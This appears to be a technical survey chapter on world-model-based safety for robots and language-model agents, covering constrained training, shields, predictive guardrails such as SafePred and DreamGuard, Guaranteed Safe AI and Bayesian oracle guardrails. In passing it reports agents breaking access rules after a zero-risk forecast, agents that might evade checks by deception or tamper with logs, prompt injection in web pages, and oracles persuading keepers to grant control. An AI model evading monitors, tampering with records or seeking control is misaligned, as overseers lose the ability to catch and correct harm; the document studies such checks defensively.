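Comparing the world model's results with real-world results is the best protection against the model's mistakes, because those mistakes don't affect what happens in the real world. When a hazard is too dangerous to test for real, developers can compare against a physics simulator or a model trained on other robots' data instead. Agreement between two evaluators is stronger evidence when they have different sources of error.

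### Training with a limit on harm

A reward with a fixed penalty for injuries requires the designer to decide in advance how many deliveries an injury is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart by adding a cost c for unsafe events and a limit b on the total expected cost:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

Here π is the policy, and the sums run over time steps t, with γ discounting later rewards and costs. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint, using a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

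maximise over π, minimise over λ: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

While the expected cost exceeds the limit, training raises λ, which penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily. Training lowers λ when the cost falls below the limit.

For example, a robot that pushes carts past people might make 10 deliveries and cause 0.01 injuries an hour. If it waits for people to move, it makes 6 deliveries an hour and causes no injuries. The hospital sets a limit of 0.002 injuries an hour. With a penalty of λ per injury, pushing is worth 10 − 0.01λ and waiting is worth 6, so the robot pushes when λ is zero and starts to wait when λ passes 400. The best policy that meets the limit pushes 20% of the time and makes 6.8 deliveries an hour.

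The method has found the exchange rate that the limit implies, 400 deliveries per injury. But the limit applies to the average cost, so this robot would still injure someone about once every 500 hours. A hospital that won't accept this has to set the limit at or near zero, where existing methods often exceeded it or failed to complete the task.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding cost predictions to the Dreamer world model. In one version, the agent trains on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The model predicts the reward and cost at each step, and a separate network estimates later costs. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward, and a weight λ sets how strongly the policy must avoid the predicted cost.

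Another version uses model-predictive control and checks which simulated action sequences have a predicted cost below the limit. If there are enough of these, it selects the ones with the highest reward from among them. Otherwise, it selects the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push a box without hitting obstacles. On five tasks where the robot saw only camera images, the version trained on rollouts earned about as much reward as earlier model-based methods and reduced total penalties for hitting obstacles by 94.3%, to nearly zero. The size of this reduction depended strongly on how the model learned to represent the scene. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar approach to driving and learns from a fixed dataset, so the agent doesn't have to practise on the road.

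All these methods limit the cost that the model predicts. If the delivery robot's model gives tipping a probability of zero, the predicted cost of pushing is zero, so λ falls to zero and the robot always pushes. The robot then causes 0.01 injuries an hour, five times the limit, even though the training records show none.

The version of SafeDreamer that trains on rollouts adjusts λ using costs from the world model, so λ can't correct for accidents that the model doesn't predict. A version that combines planning with the Lagrangian method uses costs from the agent's actual environment. An unexpected injury would then change λ, but only after it had happened.

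### Should agents learn mostly in simulation?

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should learn mostly in world models when real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. They would act in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and check results, and each real trial would improve both the agent and the model.

One of her arguments is that a world model returns results immediately, so the agent can learn from its current behaviour. If the result of a real action takes hours to arrive, the policy may have changed many times by then, and the result describes the behaviour of an old version. Standard methods correct for this by weighting each result by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the action to the old policy's. If each update makes a rare action 10% more likely, that ratio is about 117 after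 50 updates, and a few results can dominate the training.

Yang's safety argument is strongest for software, where an agent that practises in a live account could move someone's money or do something else irreversible. She also argues that the alternatives are worse, because agents that only copy experts cope poorly with unfamiliar tasks and hand-built simulators leave out much of the real world's complexity.

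There is evidence that training inside a world model works for ordinary skills. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot play unsupervised with objects on a table for up to eight hours at a time, then trained a video model on the recordings. These included missed grasps, slips and collisions, which are rare in human demonstrations. With six hours of data from each source, the model trained on play had 18% less image error on missed grasps than the one trained on demonstrations, but only 2% less on successes. Further training inside the play-based model raised policies' real-world success rates by up to 65%.

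This worked because a robot can drop a toy thousands of times without doing much harm. If the model is wrong about how a toy slips, the error will probably show up during play, and the resulting data can help train the next version of the model. Yang's loop between model and reality corrects such errors well, and would also correct a wrong estimate of how often carts stick.

For injuries, the same loop could make things worse. A robot that learns in a model where carts never tip will push past people more often than the cautious staff whose actions trained the model. Its first real deliveries would then both test the model and supply the missing accident data. Yang suggests that checking agents in a world model first could give better safety guarantees in deployment, but passing such a check guarantees very little when the model's error is larger than the acceptable accident rate.

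Developers can still train agents in simulation if they treat the result as untested. That means testing the agent in a model it didn't train in, staging the accidents that either model predicts, and starting real deliveries in empty corridors. If the robot pushes past people more often than the staff did, its behavior is no longer covered by the data used to build its model. The hospital can count pushes to catch this before anyone is hurt.

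## Checking actions against predicted consequences

A robot that has passed its tests can still propose a dangerous action. A world model can predict the consequences of each action before the robot carries it out, and a check can stop the action if the predicted risk is too high. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this shielding. For language-model agents, which type commands and click buttons, the usual term is predictive guardrail.

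### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the agent's choice only when it is unsafe. The shield has to look ahead because the last chance to prevent an accident can come long before it happens. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

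This shield needs a model that its designers supply in advance. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. If it does, the agent is safe from its first training step, however badly it has learned its task. This guarantee isn't available in a setting like a crowded hospital corridor, because nobody has a model that covers everything that might happen there.

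Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned world model instead. Their shield works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates a few hundred futures that start with this action and continue with the agent's usual policy.
3. The shield counts the futures that contain a safety violation.
4. If the estimated risk is below the limit by a set margin, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

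The margin matters because a few hundred futures are only a sample. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and 5 of 200 simulated futures end with a cart on top of someone. The estimated risk is 0.025, so a rule without a margin lets the robot push. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

0.025 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200) ) = 0.025 + 0.087 ≈ 0.11

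A cautious rule compares 0.11 with the limit and blocks the push. If the share of harmful futures stayed the same, the shield would need about 2,400 predicted futures in total before it could allow the push.

Hoeffding's bound is loose for rare events. Even if none of the 200 futures contained an accident, it would allow for an accident probability of up to 0.087, which is above the limit, so the robot could not push. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.015 in that case, so the robot could push. For 5 accidents in 200 futures, it gives 0.052, which is just above the limit.

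Both calculations cover sampling error and not model error, so they can't correct for a world model that gives tipping a probability of zero.

Goodall and Belardinelli have a separate theorem for learned models, and its guarantee is much weaker. They used 512 futures, a risk limit of 0.1 and a margin of 0.09, so the backup policy took over if more than 5 futures contained a violation. With a perfect model, the estimated risk would be within 0.09 of the true risk with 99.95% confidence. With a learned model, the theorem gives only about 75% confidence. For a look-ahead of 30 steps, it also requires the model's next-step predictions to be within 0.003 of the truth in every state. The cart model that never predicts a tip has an error of 0.001, so it meets this condition even though it misses a 3% risk of tipping over 30 pushes.

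The shield was tested on five Atari games, with rules such as "don't crash the car". Agents with the shield committed between 21% and 97% fewer violations during training than the same agents without it, and their best scores were about the same or higher. In a kung fu game, the shield reduced violations from about 427,000 to 11,000. The higher scores are probably due to the choice of games, in which losing a life also lowers the score. Each agent was trained only once, and the shield offers little protection early on, before the world model and the backup policy have learned anything.

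*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why an agent's actions need checking even when it scores well on its task. An agent without a shield learned to cross a slippery grid for a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few accidents.

### Choosing a replacement and a horizon

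After blocking an action, many shields pick a safe one at random or hand over to a fixed controller. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead uses the model to compare the safe actions and choose the one with the best predicted outcome for the task. The delivery robot might be safe for the next few seconds waiting either beside the doorway or in the middle of it, but only waiting beside it lets other people through.

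The look-ahead also has to be long enough. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot about to step onto a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A two-step prediction shows only the belt, and by the time the prediction includes the vat, the robot can't get off. Longer rollouts accumulate errors, so their shield simulates 15 steps and uses a learned estimate of violations after that. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a complete model by training a network to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions, such as crossing a junction, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with similar task performance.

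Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. If a robot makes ten separate pushes that each carry a 4.9% risk of an accident, every push passes a 5% limit, but the chance of at least one accident is 39%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole task. If the budget is 5% and the robot makes a push with a 2% risk, it has about 3% left for the rest of the task.

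A shield can use a model estimated from data. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed their safety target when data were scarce. Other shields computed a range for each probability and assumed the worst value in it. These met the target in all the tests, which used small simulated environments, but they needed up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action to earn rewards close to those possible with a known model. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the target.

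No amount of data can prove that an outcome nobody has seen is impossible. So when Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't know which outcomes can occur, they assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. A hospital that set this minimum at 0.01 could eventually wrongly conclude that carts never tip.

### SafePred

A software agent's actions can also do delayed damage. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the computer's own version of Python to get a Python project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only whether the command looks harmful would probably allow the change.

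SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model receives the task, the agent's current plan, its last few steps, a text description of the screen, a list of safety rules and the agent's proposed action. It then writes two forecasts, one of how the screen will change and one of the longer-term effects, such as whether the action will block later steps or do something irreversible. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable in this setting.

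The model also lists any rules that the action would break, and SafePred turns these into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, SafePred explains the problem, suggests a safer approach and asks the agent to revise its plan and try again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and task success rose from 22% to 35%. SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and tripled the average delay. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and success from 63.1% to 97.6%.

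The evidence about delayed harm is weaker than these figures suggest. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, an improvement of three tasks. With a general safety reminder in its instructions, the agent also followed the rules in all 44, but it completed only one of them.

### DreamGuard

SafePred runs a large language model before every action. *DreamGuard*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), instead uses a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary of the session after each step, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history. Given the task, the latest observation and the proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and derives two scores from it. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other whether the session is heading towards a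 hazard.

An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. Lin and colleagues gave the steps before each hazard a risk label that increases as the hazard approaches, so that the network would learn to detect such sequences early.

DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate score is too high. It also combines this score with two running averages of the session score. Leaving aside the weights, the formula is

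combined risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

so three fairly weak signals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined risk of 0.66. If this exceeds a second threshold, DreamGuard puts the action on hold. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe sessions, so that only a chosen share of them would raise an alarm.

The check takes 25 milliseconds on average. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually developing risks, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe sessions, on average 3.6 steps before the hazard, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. All the detection and false-alarm rates reported for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 test sessions of each kind. One false alarm in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

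DreamGuard had also trained on SafetyDrift sessions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it caught 76.9% of unsafe sessions but raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. If 1 session in 100 is unsafe, 10,000 sessions would produce about 77 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones. People who have to review that many false alarms may stop reading any alarms.

In live tests with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and kept 90% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. It can only stop actions, not suggest safer ones.

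Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred and got much worse results than Chen and colleagues, who designed it, had reported. On SafetyDrift it caught 37% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms in 44% of safe ones. Each check took at least seven seconds. These results deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues were testing a rival method, and especially because SafePred was designed for agents that operate a screen and can revise their plans. Still, the gap suggests that results on one benchmark are a poor guide to results on another.

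### Do forecasts make agents safer?

Both systems combine a forecast with other things that could improve safety, such as reminders of the rules and a second chance to choose. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tries to separate these effects by comparing three arrangements:

- No prediction: the agent acts on its own reasoning.
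- Optional prediction: the agent can ask a world model about an action, and can ignore the answer.
- Enforced prediction: a world model checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then proposes another, which goes through the same check.

Zhao and colleagues ran four agents in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about which tools and information an agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The same language model served as both agent and world model, and the forecasts followed SafePred's method. In the table, the digital results are graded scores from 0 to 100, and the household results are percentages of tasks. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task and the benchmark could confirm it did so safely.

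| Agent | Prediction | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: completion | Household: success | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 76.81 | 83.63 | 77.64 | 22.98 |
| | optional | 73.40 | 84.42 | 77.64 | 24.22 |
| | enforced | 85.10 | 82.41 | 77.64 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | none | 69.51 | 88.07 | 96.18 | 20.38 |
| | optional | 70.12 | 88.21 | 96.80 | 20.00 |
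| | enforced | 72.20 | 88.16 | 92.55 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 64.41 | 85.69 | 98.68 | 28.29 |
| | optional | 62.54 | 84.22 | 96.64 | 28.86 |
| | enforced | 74.50 | 77.26 | 94.23 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 72.51 | 89.81 | 97.50 | 27.50 |
| | optional | 75.12 | 83.31 | 95.00 | 22.00 |
| | enforced | 78.29 | 85.15 | 94.00 | 26.00 |

Enforced prediction raised safety adherence in digital work for all four agents. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, from 64.41 to 74.50, but its task completion fell from 85.69 to 77.26. In the household tasks, enforced prediction clearly increased safe successes only for Gemini, and GLM-5.3-Flash's safe success rate fell from 28.29% to 21.15%.

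Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, but its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the model was available. Either the results vary that much by chance, or mentioning the tool changes how the agent behaves. GLM's fall of 7 points is not much larger. The gains in the digital tasks are more convincing. Three runs of Qwen without prediction scored 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79, a spread of about 2 points. Qwen's gain of 8 points and GLM's gain of 10 are much larger than that, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 is not.

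Enforced prediction also used 6.31 times as many tokens in digital work, and 3.15 times as many in household tasks, as no prediction did.

Giving agents the option to consult a world model did little for safety, partly because they often did not use it. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital sessions and at most 16% of household sessions. In digital sessions, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections replaced an unsafe action with a safe one.

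Agents can fail to benefit from forecasts even when the forecasts are accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment to try actions in, for tasks such as crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes. Most agents did slightly worse on average with the copy than without it. Some rarely used it, and others misread the results or didn't use them effectively.

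### Risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves, using recorded sessions and seven prediction models. Each model predicted whether the proposed action, or one of the actions after it, would break a rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in digital work and up to three in household tasks.

Overall accuracy was often high even when recall (the share of risks that a model catches) was low. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though the decline wasn't steady. Qwen-AgentWorld, Alibaba's language world model, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Giving the models the full rules for each task helped in some cases. The task is difficult partly because the model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as how the computer or kitchen will respond. A forecast of the fourth action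 can be wrong because the agent took a different third action than predicted.

This is awkward for predictive guardrails, because their main advantage over simpler checks is supposed to be that they notice delayed harm.

### Corrupted and verified forecasts

If agents become safer because they understand the forecasts, corrupting the forecasts should make them less safe. Zhao and colleagues tested this under enforced prediction in digital tasks. In four versions, they kept each forecast's verdict (risky or not) but deleted its explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler, or garbled its key words. In a fifth, they reversed the verdict and the advice, so the guardrail approved actions it would have blocked and vice versa.

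In another test, the guardrail ran the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and reported what happened instead of forecasting it. Each cell in the table gives safety adherence, then task completion.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
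| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecasts gave the highest safety scores. Most actions are harmless, so a guardrail that blocks whatever looks harmless blocks nearly everything. The agent uses up its attempts and the work stops, so few sessions get far enough to break a rule.

Unrelated explanations also raised Qwen's safety adherence, to 88.6, but its completion fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents don't use the content of forecasts faithfully. That is true of the explanations, but the guardrail still used the verdict to decide which actions to block, so the result doesn't show that the prediction was useless. Relevant explanations seem to have helped Qwen find another way to finish the task. For Gemini, removing or corrupting the explanations lowered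 both safety and completion.

Better forecasts from the sandbox raised Gemini's safety adherence by 10 points over normal forecasts and slightly increased its completion rate. They did not improve safety for Qwen or GLM. All three agents still broke rules later in their sessions, because the sandbox checked one action at a time and couldn't ensure that later actions were safe.

One household session shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action with an instruction to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't support switching off that strip. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model identified the same hazard but estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action, and both the safety check and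 the task failed.

In other sessions, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report without further checks. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. Yet agents without a world model sometimes anticipated risks, as when one switched off a fan before cleaning it.

### What a fair evaluation must measure

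Safety scores have to account for how much work the agent did. Suppose a robot without a guardrail causes 2 accidents in 100 deliveries, and with a guardrail it completes 14 deliveries and causes none. Even if the guardrail made each delivery no safer, the robot would have about a 75% chance of completing 14 deliveries without an accident. Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks the agent completed safely and how many accidents it caused per completed task. They also need to include some tasks where the agent should stop, or the test will penalise a guardrail for blocking tasks that can't be done safely.

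Evaluators can test whether the forecasts matter by comparing the guardrail with one that blocks the same share of actions at random. If both are equally safe, the benefit comes from blocking, not prediction. Evaluators can also compare the guardrail with an agent that uses the same number of tokens to reread the rules and review its own actions, because an agent given six times the usual number of tokens might become safer without a world model. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't include either comparison.

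Tests should also show whether a failure began with the world model or with the agent's response to its warning. A world model that misses the risk needs better training, but a more accurate one may not help if the agent does harm despite a correct warning. Sandbox results can help distinguish these cases, as they did for Gemini, but evaluators have to follow each session to the end because an agent can obey a warning and then do the same damage three steps later.

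Whether the enforced-prediction guardrail helped GPT-5.6-Terra in household tasks depends on how evaluators count the tasks whose outcome the benchmark couldn't settle. With the guardrail, the model's safe success rate fell from 27.5% to 26.0% across all tasks, but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% when the unsettled tasks were excluded. Evaluators need repeated runs and clear rules for uncertain cases to interpret such small differences.

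These results also don't show how well the checks would work against an agent that tried to evade them through deception. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has no malicious aims.

Finally, an evaluation should measure how severe the remaining failures are, since a guardrail with 99% recall could still miss the one action that deletes a patient database.

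## Using a world model to bound or forbid harm

A hospital can make its robot safer with a guardrail and still not know how much risk remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to state a limit on risk and justify it, as other safety-critical industries do. For the robot, the limit might be one injury per million deliveries.

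Testing alone is a poor way to support such a limit. The hospital would need about three million deliveries without an injury, and the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the car's record becomes a poor predictor of its future safety.

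### World model, specification and verifier

Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, adds three components to the AI system:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the quantities in the model.
- A verifier checks the AI against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

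The AI can remain a black box. Some specifications don't need a world model. For example, a verifier can check from the robot's program whether "the robot never sends a push command while its stop button is pressed", because this concerns only the robot's inputs and outputs. To check whether "the robot never injures anyone", the verifier needs a model of carts and people, because injuries depend on what happens after the command.

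Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The cart examples are added here.

| Level | World model | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A robot trained on recorded deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A video model of the doorway |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A network that proposes causes of tipping and gives enough weight to the engineers' own explanation |
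| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers check every assumption about wheels, loads and floors |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | A proof that the simplified cart mechanics follow from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The rule about the stop button |

The video simulators and Qwen-AgentWorld from earlier sections are at level 1. Verifiers have their own scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Strong guarantees require level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible situations it has not covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to hold in the model.

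People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the robot to be safe in every case. For example, the person by the doorway might stay, step back or step forward. This avoids having to predict what the person will do, but if the list includes stepping in front of the cart at the last moment, the only safe robot may be one that never pushes it while anyone is near.

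### What a proof about a model covers

If the verifier uses the faulty cart model, which gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, it can validly prove that the robot will never tip a cart, however recklessly it pushes. The proof doesn't apply to real carts, because the model wrongly gives tipping a probability of 0.

To draw a conclusion about the hospital, people also need a limit on the model's error, which compounds with each step, as it does over a rollout. By Dalrymple and colleagues' rule, if the model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, a robot that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The verifier can't prove that the error is this small, so the evidence for that has to come from data about carts.

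The objection that proofs inherit the model's errors is therefore correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues respond by limiting the damage. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup controller when they disagree. The hospital can also approve the robot for a short period at a time. Approving it for 100 steps instead of 1,000 raises the 90% to 99%, although the risk returns with each new approval.

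If carts stuck three times as often as the model predicted, a monitor would soon detect the error. But if the model's only error is that it gives tipping a probability of zero, the monitor can't detect it until a cart tips.

### Keeping several theories

A developer who isn't sure which model is right can keep more than one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, weight many possible models, which they call theories, by how well each fits the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a theory τ after data D is

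P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

where P(τ) is the weight it had before any data. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for each action.

They compare the theories to the members of a committee, one of whom is right. The right member may be outvoted, but a committee that always follows its most worried member will almost never act. Their method follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

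They prove two main versions. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and it picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm probability. After some finite amount of data, which the theorem doesn't specify, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one.

The second version drops the independence assumption, which a robot would violate because its own choices determine what it observes. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose α is less than δ × P(τ\*), where τ\* is the true theory and P(τ\*) is its starting weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

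true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

for every action at every time. So δ covers the whole deployment, not just one decision.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered and starts with a weight above zero. It also assumes that someone can calculate the weights exactly and that every theory comes with a definition of harm.

### An example with two theories

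Suppose a hospital considers only two theories. In the first, which starts with a weight of 0.9, carts never tip. In the second, which starts with a weight of 0.1, they tip once in 1,000 pushes. The hospital wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. It chooses α = 0.004. The table shows what happens if staff push carts and none tips.

| Pushes without a tip | Weight of "one in 1,000" | Average risk over both theories | Cautious limit |
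|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.0055 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 0.0020 | 0.000002 | 0 |

If the hospital accepts a risk of 0.0005 per push, a guardrail that uses the average lets the robot push from the start. The cautious guardrail blocks it until 3,319 pushes have passed without a tip, when the worrying theory's weight falls below 0.004. If carts do tip once in 1,000 pushes, there is a 3.6% chance that none tips in those pushes and the guardrail wrongly drops the true theory. This is within the 5% the hospital accepted.

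The first version of the method would never let the robot push. The theory that carts never tip predicts no harm, so its product is always zero, and the method picks the other theory however small its weight. Even if carts never tipped, the limit would still be 0.001 after a billion pushes.

Neither version helps if the true theory is not among the candidates. If carts tip once in 100 pushes on a wet floor and neither theory includes the floor's condition, the guarantee doesn't apply. The hospital could add more theories, but then each one starts with less weight. With a million equally weighted theories, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail has to account for very unlikely theories.

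### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, with ten arms to choose from. The agent could see ten yes-or-no features of each arm but didn't know which features raised the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls, but ended early if a reward exceeded a threshold and made the machine explode. The agent therefore had a reason to choose the arms most likely to cause an explosion.

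When α was near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were common. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this small test, the method had no clear advantage over averaging except when it blocked almost every action.

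As with shields, limiting the risk of each action didn't limit the total risk. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, which no real guardrail could do, there were many explosions when it allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per pull.

The paper lists further problems to solve before anyone could use the method on a real agent. Calculating the weights for realistic theories takes a lot of computation, and so does searching for a cautious theory before each action. A neural network could approximate both, but the agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

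An agent might also tamper with the records. Harm could mean that someone is injured under one theory, and that the log records an injury under another. As long as the log is accurate, both theories fit the evidence equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

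### A predictor without goals

For a complex environment, weighing the theories would require a very capable AI, which might have goals of its own. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an AI locked in a perfect box affects the world through its answers, and might persuade its keepers to give it more control. One remedy it proposes is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe.

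*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor trained to explain the world but given no reason to change it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a research organisation developing the system.

The design separates facts from claims. If the night shift writes "no injuries" in its log, the training data records only that they wrote it. The predictor has to estimate separately the probability that nobody was hurt, so developers can ask it about what happened rather than what people would say happened.

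Developers also fit the predictor to a fixed dataset and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. After training, the predictor can act as a guardrail. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with giving no answer.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

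P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. For example, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can raise that share at most a hundredfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

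Those two numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. It argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. To let an agent carry out a long, harmful plan, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk at each step while staying accurate elsewhere. The paper argues that C is small because nothing in training rewards this pattern of errors.

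This is a reasonable argument against the danger of a predictor with hidden goals. It doesn't cover errors caused by missing data, so a Scientist AI with no data on carts tipping over could still give the wrong risk. It also doesn't cover human misuse, attacks through malicious inputs or the safety of agents built around the predictor. There is not yet a working algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts, only a list of requirements. LawZero says its current research is on agentic extensions, which the theorem doesn't cover. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

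### Defining harm by what would have happened

All these methods need a definition of harm, and counting bad outcomes isn't enough. Suppose that 2 in every 100 patients who walk down a corridor fall when no robot is there. The hospital tries two robots that walk beside them:

- Robot A prevents one of the two falls and causes none.
- Robot B prevents both falls but knocks over one patient who would otherwise have been fine.

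One patient in 100 falls with either robot, so a limit on falls can't distinguish them. But only Robot B harms anyone. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) captures the difference by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. In simplified form,

harm = E[max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))]

where U measures how good an outcome is and E is the average over what might happen. The maximum with zero stops a benefit to one patient from cancelling out an injury to another. If a fall costs 1 and the default is having no robot, Robot A's harm is 0 and Robot B's is 0.01 per patient.

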